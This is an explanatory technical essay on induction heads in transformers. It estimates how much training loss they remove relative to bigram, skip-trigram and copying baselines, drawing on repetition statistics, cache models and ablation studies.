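# How Much Training Loss Induction Heads Remove, and Whether That Explains Why They Form

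## Induction heads and the simpler predictors they improve on

An induction head is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that continues patterns already present in a text. If "B" came after "A" earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the induction head raises the probability that the model gives to "B". This works for any A and B, even if they were never next to each other in the training data. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the mechanism by analyzing the weights of very small transformers. It needs two components in different layers, with the first passing its output to the second, and they found it in networks with two layers but not in networks with one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through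 training and saw induction heads form early in models of every size with more than one layer.

Training changes a network's weights to lower its prediction error, so an obvious explanation for induction heads is that they lower it a great deal. How much they lower it depends on how well the network could predict without them. A transformer has several simpler ways to predict the next word, some of which already copy from earlier in the text.

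### Tokens, loss and nats

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but rarer words and names often break into pieces. This matters for induction because the pieces of a split name appear in the same order each time the name recurs. Elhage and colleagues suggest looking at "Dursley" and "Potters" in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book to see induction heads at work.

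The loss measures how badly the model predicted. At each position it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over all N positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Heintz's (2026) lecture slides on language models explain that the loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a long text is a product of many probabilities, which the logarithm turns into a sum. The weights that make the training text most probable also give the lowest loss.

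Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0 nats if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if it gave it probability 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it probability 1/100. Lowering the loss by one nat means giving the correct token about 2.7 times the probability. An average doesn't show how an improvement is spread across tokens. An improvement of 0.1 nats per token could mean about 10% more probability on every token, or a gain of 2 nats (more than seven times the probability) on one token in twenty and no change on the rest.

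### What a network can predict without induction

A transformer has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

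Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can read, and scores each position by how well its key matches the query. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A head is said to attend to a position when the weight there is large. The head reads from all the positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Separate learned parameters determine where a head reads and what it does with the contents. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, so none can use the output of another in the same layer. Standard transformers also have a small feed-forward network in each layer, which works on one position at a time, but Elhage and colleagues left these networks out of most of their analysis.

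Take this text, and treat each word as one token:

> Aunt Sally met Cousin Emma. Then Aunt

The next word is "Sally". A model with no attention layers can use only the current token, "Aunt", so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token followed "Aunt" in the training data. A table of these frequencies for every token is called a bigram table. It works well for predicting "Obama" after "Barack", but badly here, because "Sally" is one of hundreds of names that could follow "Aunt". Deeper models keep this direct route from token to prediction, and Elhage and colleagues found that it tends to represent the bigram statistics that the rest of the model doesn't cover.

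One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, which use a learned table to predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token at any distance. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a skip-trigram can raise the probability of "mind". A single head cannot represent every three-way combination freely, because it stores the table as two factors, one linking the earlier token to the current token and one linking the earlier token to the prediction. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors but did not determine how much they add to the loss.

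The single-layer heads mostly copied, however. By a summary measure of the weights, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were significantly devoted to copying. A copying head attends to tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their probability. At the second "Aunt" it would attend to names, because names follow "Aunt", and so it would raise the probability of "Emma" as well as "Sally". Some of these heads come close to induction in special cases. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. A copying head can attend from "R" back to the single-token "Ralph" and predict "alph".

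A trained one-layer network may do better than any table of skip-trigrams, so the two are different standards of comparison. The network's attention weights must add up to one, so a strong match at one token takes weight away from the others. A single head can therefore make the effect of one earlier token depend on whether another is present.

### Why one layer cannot tell Sally from Emma

In the first layer, a head's score for reading from position $j$ while predicting at position $i$ has the form

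$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W x_j$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and each $x$ is the starting vector at that position. That vector encodes the token and, in many models, its place in the text. It encodes nothing about the neighbouring tokens. The vector at "Sally" is the same whether "Aunt" or "Cousin" came before it.

Swapping the two titles gives "Cousin Sally met Aunt Emma. Then Aunt", where the right continuation is "Emma". But "Sally" and "Emma" are in the same positions as before, and the current token is still "Aunt", so both scores are unchanged, and so is the ratio between the two attention weights. Without position information, a single attention layer must make the same prediction for both texts, because they contain exactly the same tokens. If the two texts are equally common, it does best by giving each name a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

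A single layer could in principle get around this by using the positions of "Aunt" and "Cousin", but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that its size would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text. *Attention with Markov* reports that when trained on sequences where each token depends only on the one before it, transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, while single-layer ones learned a fixed table of transitions or got no further than predicting the overall token frequencies.

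### How two heads do it

The circuit moves the missing information into place before the second head uses it. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies what it finds there, writing "Aunt" at "Sally" and "Cousin" at "Emma". *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) adds that the head remaps the embedding as it copies, so the vector at "Sally" can hold "this token is Sally" and "the token before was Aunt" separately.

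In the second layer, at the second "Aunt", the induction head forms its query from the current token and compares this query with the part of each key that came from the previous-token head. The key at "Sally" matches, so the induction head attends there, reads the token at that position, and raises the logit for "Sally". In the swapped text, the previous-token head would have written "Aunt" at "Emma", and the induction head would have attended there instead.

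The same step in symbols: write $e(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $P$ for the remapping. After the first layer the vector at position $j$ is roughly $e(t_j) + P\,e(t_{j-1})$, and, if the query uses only the current token, the second-layer score becomes

$$s_{ij} = e(t_i)^\top W e(t_j) + e(t_i)^\top W P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

Only the first term was available to a single layer. When $WP$ matches each token with itself, the second term is large if the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token.

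Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, meaning that where a later head attends depends on keys containing information that an earlier head wrote at the attended position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another way to produce the same behaviour, through the query. A first-layer head finds the earlier "Aunt" and retrieves its position, and the second-layer head then attends to the position after that one. This is Q-composition, which also needs two layers. It requires the residual stream to contain position information, which is absent in models with rotary position encoding, a common design that applies position inside the attention computation instead.

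If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' model attend to a marker at the start of the text and contribute nothing. If it has, it hardly matters which tokens are involved, so the heads can be tested on random ones. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. Using random tokens excludes the copying heads, which depend on learned knowledge of which tokens plausibly follow others.

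In large models, induction heads can use more than an exact token match. The example above adapts one from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text in which "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally". Earlier heads carried "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, but later heads attended there partly because it held a name of any kind and partly because it held the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, roughly as a bigram table would. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads in all layers of the same model. The early ones often copy literally, while later ones match more loosely, for example on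 a rhyme, and then copy in the ordinary way.

### The payoff and its baseline

The payoff of the circuit is the loss without it minus the loss with it:

$$\text{payoff} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

"Without" is the difficult word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three predictors reach the second "Aunt" in the original text:

| Predictor | What it uses | Probability of "Sally" | Loss at this token |
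|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | the current token | 0.01 | 4.61 nats |
| Copying head | the current token and the names that occurred earlier | 0.45 | 0.80 nats |
| Induction head | the current token and what followed it last time | 0.90 | 0.11 nats |

Induction lowers the loss at this token by 4.5 nats relative to the bigram table and by 0.69 relative to the copying head. If one token in fifty were like this one and nothing changed elsewhere, the average reduction would be 0.09 nats per token against the bigram table and 0.014 against the copying head. Both figures are correct, because the reduction depends on the baseline. The average is also a net figure, since induction can raise the loss at some tokens. If the text had continued "Then Aunt Martha", the induction head would have shifted probability towards "Sally" and away from the right answer, increasing the loss there.

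Real baselines differ in the same way. One can train a network that cannot form the circuit, switch the circuit off in a network that has it, or compare a network just before and just after the circuit forms. A network that never had induction heads will have used its capacity for other things, unlike one whose induction heads have just been switched off.

Those other uses matter for explaining why the circuit forms. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads seemed to take no part in composition and to act as extra skip-trigram heads. They speculated that a couple of induction heads "outcompete" a few potential skip-trigram heads for places in the second layer, and that no other form of composition does. The diagram behind this speculation contained a software error, and the corrected version shows more composition, which weakens the claim about other forms. Comparing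 induction with skip-trigrams still seems right, because a second-layer head that performs induction could have stored skip-trigrams instead. The gain from induction is therefore the difference in how much loss the two uses would remove.

It is still unclear how much induction heads lower the loss relative to each baseline, at which tokens they lower it, and whether the size of the reduction explains why training builds a two-layer circuit. The answers bear on whether gradient descent, which trains a network through many small weight changes in directions that lower the loss, is biased towards shallow computations over those that need several layers in sequence. If induction heads form only where they lower the loss far more than any one-layer substitute, that would suggest such a bias. If they form even when the reduction is small, either the bias is weak or the size of the reduction does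 not determine whether they form.

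## Estimating the payoff from how often text repeats itself

One can estimate the payoff without training a network by counting how often a token that recurs in a text is followed by the same token as before. It is harder to estimate how much probability a simpler predictor would have given that next token anyway.

### The gain of an ideal copier

Suppose that at a share $f$ of positions the current token has occurred before, so there is a candidate to copy, namely the token that followed it last time. The candidate is right with probability $r$, and the baseline gives it probability $q$. A copier changes this to $p$ and multiplies the probabilities of all other tokens by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, so that the total stays at one. If the candidate is right, the loss falls by $\ln(p/q)$. If it is wrong, the loss changes by the logarithm of the factor applied to the other tokens. The average gain at such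 a position is therefore

$$r \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero at $p = r$, so the best copier is exactly as confident as its candidates are reliable. If it is also gated, meaning that it leaves the baseline alone where there is no candidate, its payoff in nats per token is

$$\text{payoff} = f\left[\, r \ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q} \,\right]$$

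The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability $r$ to one that lands heads with probability $q$. The divergence is zero when $r = q$, so a repeat doesn't reduce the loss if the baseline already gave the follower the right probability.

With the invented values $f = 0.2$ and $r = 0.4$, the copier gains 0.56 nats per match over a bigram table that assigns the candidates $q = 0.05$, or about 0.11 nats per token overall. A skip-trigram baseline already raises the probability of tokens that occurred earlier. If it assigns the candidates $q = 0.15$, the gain falls to 0.18 nats per match and about 0.04 per token, about a third as much.

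The table gives the payoff in nats per token for other values of $r$, with $f$ still at 0.2:

| Reliability $r$ | Against $q = 0.05$ | Against $q = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| 0.6 | 0.229 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.381 | 0.210 |

Doubling $f$ doubles the payoff, but doubling $r$ can increase it far more. At $q = 0.15$, going from $r = 0.2$ to $r = 0.4$ multiplies the payoff by about twenty, because the bracket grows roughly as the square of the difference between $r$ and $q$ when the two are close, and that difference rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A few reliable repeats can therefore give a larger payoff than many unreliable ones. If only 2% of positions had a candidate, with $r = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, the payoff would be 0.053 nats per token, compared with 0.037 from ten times as many matches at $r = 0.4$ and $q = 0.15$.

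The formula holds only if the copier is perfectly calibrated. A copier that assigned its candidates probability 0.9 when they were right only 40% of the time would raise the average loss by 0.11 nats per token relative to the $q = 0.15$ baseline.

It also uses one value of $q$ for all matches, which can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose $r$ is 0.4 at every match, but the baseline gives the right probability, 0.4, at half the matches and 0.05 at the other half. The true payoff is then 0.056 nats per token. Using 0.05 for every match gives twice that, while using the average, 0.225, gives 0.015. The formula is therefore useful for estimating the order of magnitude and seeing which quantities matter, but not for making a precise prediction.

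### How often text repeats

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measures repetition frequency and repetition reliability in real text, which are close to $f$ and $r$, and uses them to predict whether induction heads form. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four complete a pair that appeared earlier (A B and E F), so the reliability is 0.5.

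In English web text, frequency and reliability both rise with context length, the number of tokens the model can see at once. Frequency grows roughly with the logarithm of the length, while the growth in reliability slows down. Over 95% of contexts of 16 tokens or fewer contained no repeated pair. At 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues describe contexts without one as very rare, if they exist.

Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, already appear earlier in their 4,000-token context. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) find that 31.7% of training tokens in the Pile, a mixed collection that many open models train on, complete a pair of tokens already seen in the context, or 52.5% if near-identical tokens count as the same. If we ignore the differences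 between the two collections, $f$ would be about 0.6 and $r$ about 0.53. With $q = 0.15$, the formula then gives 0.23 nats per token, six times the figure in the illustration.

That is almost certainly too high, partly because of how repeats are counted. In a long text, a common token such as "the" will already have been followed by dozens of different tokens, and the next pair counts as a repeat if it matches any of them. The measured reliability is therefore higher than the chance that a particular one of those tokens comes next.

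Subword tokens also raise the count, as Aoyama and colleagues point out. If a tokenizer splits a surname into four pieces, each recurrence of the name adds three repeated pairs inside it. If the tokenizer kept the name whole, a recurrence would add none, unless the word before it was also the same. This inflation matters when comparing text measured in words with text measured in tokens. But the gain on those pieces is still real, because a subword model has to predict them, and they are often the reliable kind of repeat for which the formula gives the largest gain.

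### Why many repeats pay little

Some repetition comes simply from common tokens being common. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) works out how many repeats to expect from frequencies alone. For an item that makes up a share $p$ of a text of length $T$, its calculation amounts to

$$Tp - (1 - e^{-Tp})$$

which is the expected number of occurrences minus the chance that there is a first one. A word that makes up 5% of all text would produce about 2 repeats in 64 tokens and about 50 in 1,024. Adding this up over all items shows that, in short texts, the number of repeats depends on the sum of the squared frequencies, so the commonest items dominate.

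Repeats of this kind carry no information about what comes next. In a corpus generated by sampling each token from a fixed bigram table, pairs would repeat constantly, but induction could not improve on the table because $r$ would equal $q$ at every match. Induction can do better on real text only to the extent that a pair, after occurring once, becomes more likely than its usual frequency suggests.

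*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) excludes repeated pairs that a network could have memorized. It counts a token as a recall hit if the token completes a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the context and at most 1,250 times in the training data. In the Pile, 6.4% of tokens qualify, compared with 31.7% that complete any repeated pair. *Just read twice* (2024) uses the same kind of test and gives the example of a bistro called "Maison Bergey", whose name recurs more than 700 tokens later.

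The cutoff is a rough substitute for $q$, since $q$ depends on how often the pair occurs relative to its first token. "The committee" may be frequent in a large corpus, but "committee" is still an unlikely word after "the", so copying it could help a good deal. If a rare token is always followed by the same token, the pair is also rare, but copying is unnecessary. The 6.4% therefore leaves out some useful repeats and includes some useless ones.

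On the hits themselves, copying makes a large difference. Arora and colleagues compared transformers with networks that use convolutions, which combine earlier tokens with learned weights that depend on their distance and not on what the tokens are. The models in this comparison have between 125 and 169 million parameters, and the loss is in nats:

| Model | Recall hits | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
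| Attention (transformer) | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Convolution only | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Hyena (convolution with gating) | 1.61 | 2.51 |
| RWKV (recurrent, similar to gated convolution) | 1.74 | 2.51 |

The transformer's loss is lowest on the tokens where the convolution-only model's loss is highest. The difference of 2.47 nats on these tokens, which make up 6.4% of the total, averages to 0.16 nats per token overall. The same calculation against Hyena, which can recall some associations, gives 0.05. Both figures are of the same order as the illustration, but neither isolates the payoff of induction heads, because the networks differ in other ways and the transformer may use other heads on these tokens. The selection also favours copying, since a token counts as a hit only if the repetition happened. The loss added by copying wrongly falls on the other tokens, where attention and the gated models perform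 almost equally.

### What caches and pointers gained before transformers

Researchers were adding copying to language models by hand long before anyone found induction heads. Their models show how much loss copying can remove, though relative to a different baseline. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, trace the idea to the cache models of the late 1980s, which recorded recent words and raised their probabilities. They point out that "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on the Wikipedia page about tigers but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, so a word that has appeared once on a page is far more likely than usual to appear again.

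*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured this kind of recurrence in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and attributed models' tendency to repeat tokens to it. The measure was the probability that a token comes next, given how many times it has already occurred in a 1,024-token window. A copying head in a single attention layer can exploit this recurrence, so this part of the gain from copying does not count toward the payoff of the two-layer circuit.

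The neural cache of Grave and colleagues does more. They start with a trained recurrent network, a type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it in a vector. At each step $i$ the cache stores the summary $h_i$ together with the word that came next, $x_{i+1}$. To predict after step $t$, it compares the current summary with the stored ones:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i<t,\; x_{i+1}=w} \exp(\theta\, h_t^\top h_i)$$

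If $\theta$ is zero, all earlier words count equally and this is an ordinary word cache. As $\theta$ increases, words that followed contexts similar to the current one count for more. An induction head does something similar, but it matches one token rather than a summary of the whole text so far. The final prediction is a weighted average of the cache's and the network's predictions.

Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, instead trained the copying mechanism together with the network. Their model either points at one of the last 100 words and copies it, or points at an extra item, the sentinel, in which case the ordinary network makes the prediction. The sentinel acts as the gate that the formula assumes.

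Both groups reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities gives the gain in nats:

| Copying method | Test text | Perplexity without and with copying | Gain (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural cache | Penn Treebank | 82.3 → 72.1 | 0.13 |
| Neural cache, 2,000 words | WikiText-2 | 99.3 → 68.9 | 0.37 |
| Neural cache, 2,000 words | WikiText-103 | 48.7 → 40.8 | 0.18 |
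| Pointer sentinel | Penn Treebank | 80.6 → 70.9 | 0.13 |
| Pointer sentinel | WikiText-2 | 100.9 → 80.8 | 0.22 |

These results fit the formula. The gains are smallest on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles. The version used keeps only the 10,000 most common words, so it has few rare names to copy. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same Wikipedia articles for testing, but WikiText-103 has about fifty times as much training text. The gain from the cache was half as large on WikiText-103, presumably because the better-trained network already gave the repeated words more probability. Merity and colleagues found the largest improvements on rare words. Their model relied heavily on copying for "Rosenthal", a name that occurred three times in training, though it also copied common words such as "billion".

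Without a good gate, a cache can help on some text and hurt on other text. Grave and colleagues tested theirs on LAMBADA, in which the task is to guess the last word of a short passage from a novel. In the main set, where that word appears earlier in more than 83% of passages, the cache cut the perplexity from 4,088 to 138, lowering the loss by 3.4 nats. In a control set, where it appears earlier in only 14%, the cache raised the perplexity from 94 to 129, raising the loss by 0.3 nats. The cache had the same weight everywhere, and no single weight suited both sets.

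Simpler caches, which count recent word sequences, had mixed results. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found no improvement in English over a plain n-gram model, which predicts from the last few words. But Merity and colleagues list an earlier result in which a cache lowered the perplexity of a five-word model from 141.2 to 125.7, a 0.12-nat reduction in loss. Larger caches seem to help most on unfamiliar text, where the baseline is weak. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (2017), Grave, Cisse and Joulin stored millions of past states and reported significant gains for trained models on new kinds of text.

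These figures cover all copying, including the kind that one attention layer can do. They are also per word and relative to recurrent networks, which compress the whole text into one vector. The benefit of induction in a transformer, relative to what a single layer can do, could well be smaller.

### A copier that also smooths

A strict copier takes its prediction entirely from what followed the current token before. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that the same circuit can do something more useful, which statisticians call smoothing: it holds back some probability for followers that have not occurred yet. With matching on one token, their result for the probability of a next token $m$ is

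$$p(m) = \frac{e^{\beta} N_{\text{match}}(m) + N_{\text{other}}(m) + e^{\kappa}/V}{e^{\beta} N_{\text{match}} + N_{\text{other}} + e^{\kappa}}$$

$N_{\text{match}}(m)$ is how many times $m$ followed the current token earlier in the text, and $N_{\text{other}}(m)$ is how many times it followed any other token. $N_{\text{match}}$ and $N_{\text{other}}$ are the totals over all $m$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. $\beta$ sets how strongly the head weights matches over non-matches, and $\kappa$ sets how much attention it gives to the marker at the start of the text.

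If $\beta$ is very large and there is no marker, the circuit simply counts past followers. It then gives zero probability to any token that has not followed the current one before, and a single such token makes the loss infinite. A smaller $\beta$ mixes in the other words of the text, as a word cache does. The start marker adds a fixed amount to every count. D'Angelo and colleagues show that, with strong matching, this can reproduce a classical rule that adds a constant $\alpha$ to each:

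$$p(m) = \frac{N_{\text{match}}(m) + \alpha}{N_{\text{match}} + \alpha V}$$

With five possible tokens and $\alpha = 1$, a follower seen once gets a probability of 2/6, or 0.33, and a follower seen ten times out of ten gets 11/15, or 0.73. The copier's probability rises with the evidence, much as the ideal copier's $p$ should follow $r$. Elhage and colleagues had found that induction heads attend to the start marker when nothing matches. In this account, attending to the marker is useful even when there is a match, because it makes the prediction less confident.

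D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of five tokens, where each token depended on the previous two and every sequence had its own random rules. They used circuits that match on two tokens and give partial matches less weight. They measured the divergence between predicted and true probabilities, which is the loss above the lowest possible. Counting only exact matches did badly on short sequences, which had few of them. Trained transformers, including one of standard design, came close to the best possible predictor with or without a start marker.

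In another version of the task, contexts ending in the same token had similar rules, so partial matches were informative. The transformers beat every fixed $\alpha$ that the researchers tried on this version. A hand-built circuit with two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained models.

Smoothing makes the reduction in loss larger than strict copying would suggest, because wrong copies add less loss and partial matches also become useful. The experiments can't show how much larger the reduction is in natural language, because their rules were new in every sequence. A fixed bigram table couldn't have captured those rules, whereas in real text it predicts many repeats well.

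Smoothing also makes it harder to say what the second layer contributes. The $N_{\text{other}}$ term needs no information about neighbouring tokens, so a single attention layer could supply it. If an induction head in a language model smooths this way, switching it off removes both the matching and that part of the prediction, so the rise in loss would overstate what the model gains from composing two layers.

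## Measuring the loss when the circuit is missing or removed

Researchers can measure how much loss induction heads remove more directly from trained networks than from text statistics. They can compare networks that have these heads with networks that cannot form them, or switch the heads off and measure the change in loss.

### One layer against several

Olsson and colleagues trained small transformers with one to six layers, some with feed-forward networks and some without. All had the same width and twelve heads per layer, and models trained on the same dataset received the same text in the same order. The one-layer model is a natural baseline because it was trained on the same data but could not form the circuit.

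Early in training, the loss curves of the small deeper models stay close to that of the one-layer model. They first separate while induction heads are forming, at a bump that appears in the deeper models' curves but not in the one-layer model's.

The two-layer model has 24 heads and the one-layer model has 12, so the two-layer model could have stored more skip-trigrams from the start. If the extra skip-trigrams had lowered its loss much, it should have pulled ahead before the bump. It didn't, so most of the gap that opens at the bump probably comes from composition between layers. This argument is weaker for later training, when the one-layer model may have filled its 12 heads and extra heads would lower the loss more. Olsson and colleagues also warn that, in larger models, other kinds of composition may form in the same short period and account for part of the change.

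A cleaner baseline would keep the number of heads fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that a two-layer attention-only model without composition is just a one-layer model with extra heads, so comparing a two-layer model to a one-layer model with 24 heads would isolate what composition adds. This comparison would also test their speculation that induction heads "outcompete" a few skip-trigram heads, since all 24 heads in the one-layer model could implement skip-trigrams.

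The bump must reflect a large or widespread change, because the loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on the curve. Their main numerical measure is the in-context learning score, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In a recorded Stanford talk, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, puts the score at about 0.1 nats for one-layer models and 0.4 for deeper ones. The difference of 0.3 does not measure how much the average loss fell, because a model that improved equally at both positions would have a lower loss but the same score.

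Arora and colleagues' comparison of transformers with convolutional and recurrent networks also uses baselines that never had the circuit. Weighting their losses by the share of tokens in each group (6.4% recall hits, 93.6% other tokens) shows where the transformer's advantage lies, in nats per token:

| Baseline | Advantage from recall hits | Advantage from other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
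| Convolution only | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Hyena | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| RWKV | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Most of the advantage over the convolution-only network comes from tokens that are not recall hits. The total advantage over the two stronger baselines is about a tenth as large and comes entirely from recall hits. This difference in size is a reason to distrust any estimate of the loss reduction that uses a weak baseline. A one-layer transformer can already copy crudely, so it is probably closer to the stronger baselines on recall hits, although Arora and colleagues' comparison did not include one.

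### Splitting a trained model's prediction into paths

Elhage and colleagues took a trained two-layer attention-only model and measured how much each type of path through it lowered the loss. Their method relies on the fact that a head's output is a linear function of what it reads once its attention weights are fixed. Ignoring normalization, the model's output is then a sum:

$$\text{logits} = U\Big(x + \sum_{a} a(x) + \sum_{b} b(x) + \sum_{a,b} b(a(x))\Big)$$

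Here $x$ is the token embeddings, $a$ is a first-layer head, $b$ is a second-layer head, and $U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into logits. The term with $x$ alone is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. The next two sums contain the paths through a single head. In the last sum, a second-layer head passes on content that a first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition because it affects the values a head carries but not where it attends.

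To find out what each part contributes, they run the model on the same text several times:

1. Run it normally and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it with those weights forced. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream, so that only the direct path reaches the prediction. Record the loss.
3. Run it with the same weights, adding the head outputs saved in step 2. Every head had read only token embeddings in that step, so this brings in the single-head paths. Record the loss again and save the new head outputs.
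4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. The second-layer heads had now also read what the first layer wrote, so this brings in the two-head paths and restores the full model.

Each set of paths contributes the fall in loss that occurs when it is added. Single-head paths contributed by far the most, and those in the second layer contributed much more than those in the first. The direct path was also useful. In the Stanford talk, Olah puts the contribution of the two-head paths at 0.3 nats. With twelve heads in each layer, there are 144 two-head paths, so each contributes about 0.002 nats on average.

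The 0.3 nats for paths through two heads doesn't include the benefit of K-composition, even though the induction circuit spans two layers. The first layer's output determines where the induction head attends, and the method keeps that attention fixed. In the "Aunt Sally" example, step 1 saves the induction head's attention to "Sally". When step 3 removes the previous-token head's output from what the induction head reads, the head still attends to "Sally" and copies the name from its embedding. The method therefore counts the whole benefit of K-composition towards the single-head paths of the second layer.

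That contribution also doesn't equal the loss that induction heads remove, because it includes second-layer heads that perform no induction and is measured against a poor baseline. The baseline is the direct path alone, which should predict worse than a complete bigram table because it mostly fills in what the heads leave out.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example in which each path through a model, taken alone, favors a wrong token. A one-layer model had to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The direct path gave most support to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". The correct token, "E", was the only one that all three paths scored fairly highly. Removing two of the paths would leave a badly calibrated predictor, and its loss would be a poor estimate of the loss of a model trained to use only the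 remaining path.

Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of their method could isolate K-composition. One variant would remove the previous-token head's output from the induction heads' keys and let their attention change. That would measure how much the induction heads' effect on the loss depends on this output, though the rest of the model would still have learned to rely on the induction heads.

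### Switching off heads in small models

At many points in training, Olsson and colleagues tested their small models with one attention head removed at a time. They ran more than 50,000 of these ablations and evaluated each on 10,000 examples. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They consider the evidence only suggestive for models with feed-forward networks.

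These experiments show that the heads cause most of the score, but the score can move differently from the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500:

| Head removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| An induction head | 4.02 | 3.90 | 0.12 |
| A head that uses general word statistics | 4.40 | 3.90 | 0.50 |

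Removing the third head damages the model more at token 50 and equally at token 500, yet the score goes up. Olsson and colleagues saw this kind of increase for most of the non-induction heads. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted either by ordinary means or by copying from the context. When an ablation damages the ordinary means, copying can help more, especially later in the text, where there is more to copy from.

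Removing one head at a time can also greatly understate the combined effect of several heads. Suppose that the rest of a network gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 and that two induction heads each raise its logit by 3. Together they bring the probability to about 0.96. Removing either one leaves it at 0.51 and raises the loss by 0.62 nats, but removing both raises the loss by 2.95 nats. The two separate effects add up to only 1.24 nats. The gap arises because raising a logit lowers the loss less and less once the probability is high, not because either head changes its behavior to compensate for the other.

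Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. Ablating one head in a model with $N$ parameters takes computation proportional to $N$, and the number of heads grows roughly as $N^{0.33}$. Ablating every head in turn therefore takes computation proportional to about $N^{1.33}$, so a model a thousand times larger requires about ten thousand times as much computation.

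### What replaces the missing output

The measured loss also depends on what replaces the head's output. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on a constant that the head adds at every position. Zeroing removes this constant along with the part of the output that varies with the text. Using the head's average output keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* examines an induction-like feature in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. A feature here is a pattern of activity found by a separate network trained to break the model's internal vectors into simpler parts. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%. Zero ablation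 alone would have suggested that this head drives the feature. These figures come from a single run. They measure feature activity, so they can't be converted into nats, but the same problem affects measurements of loss.

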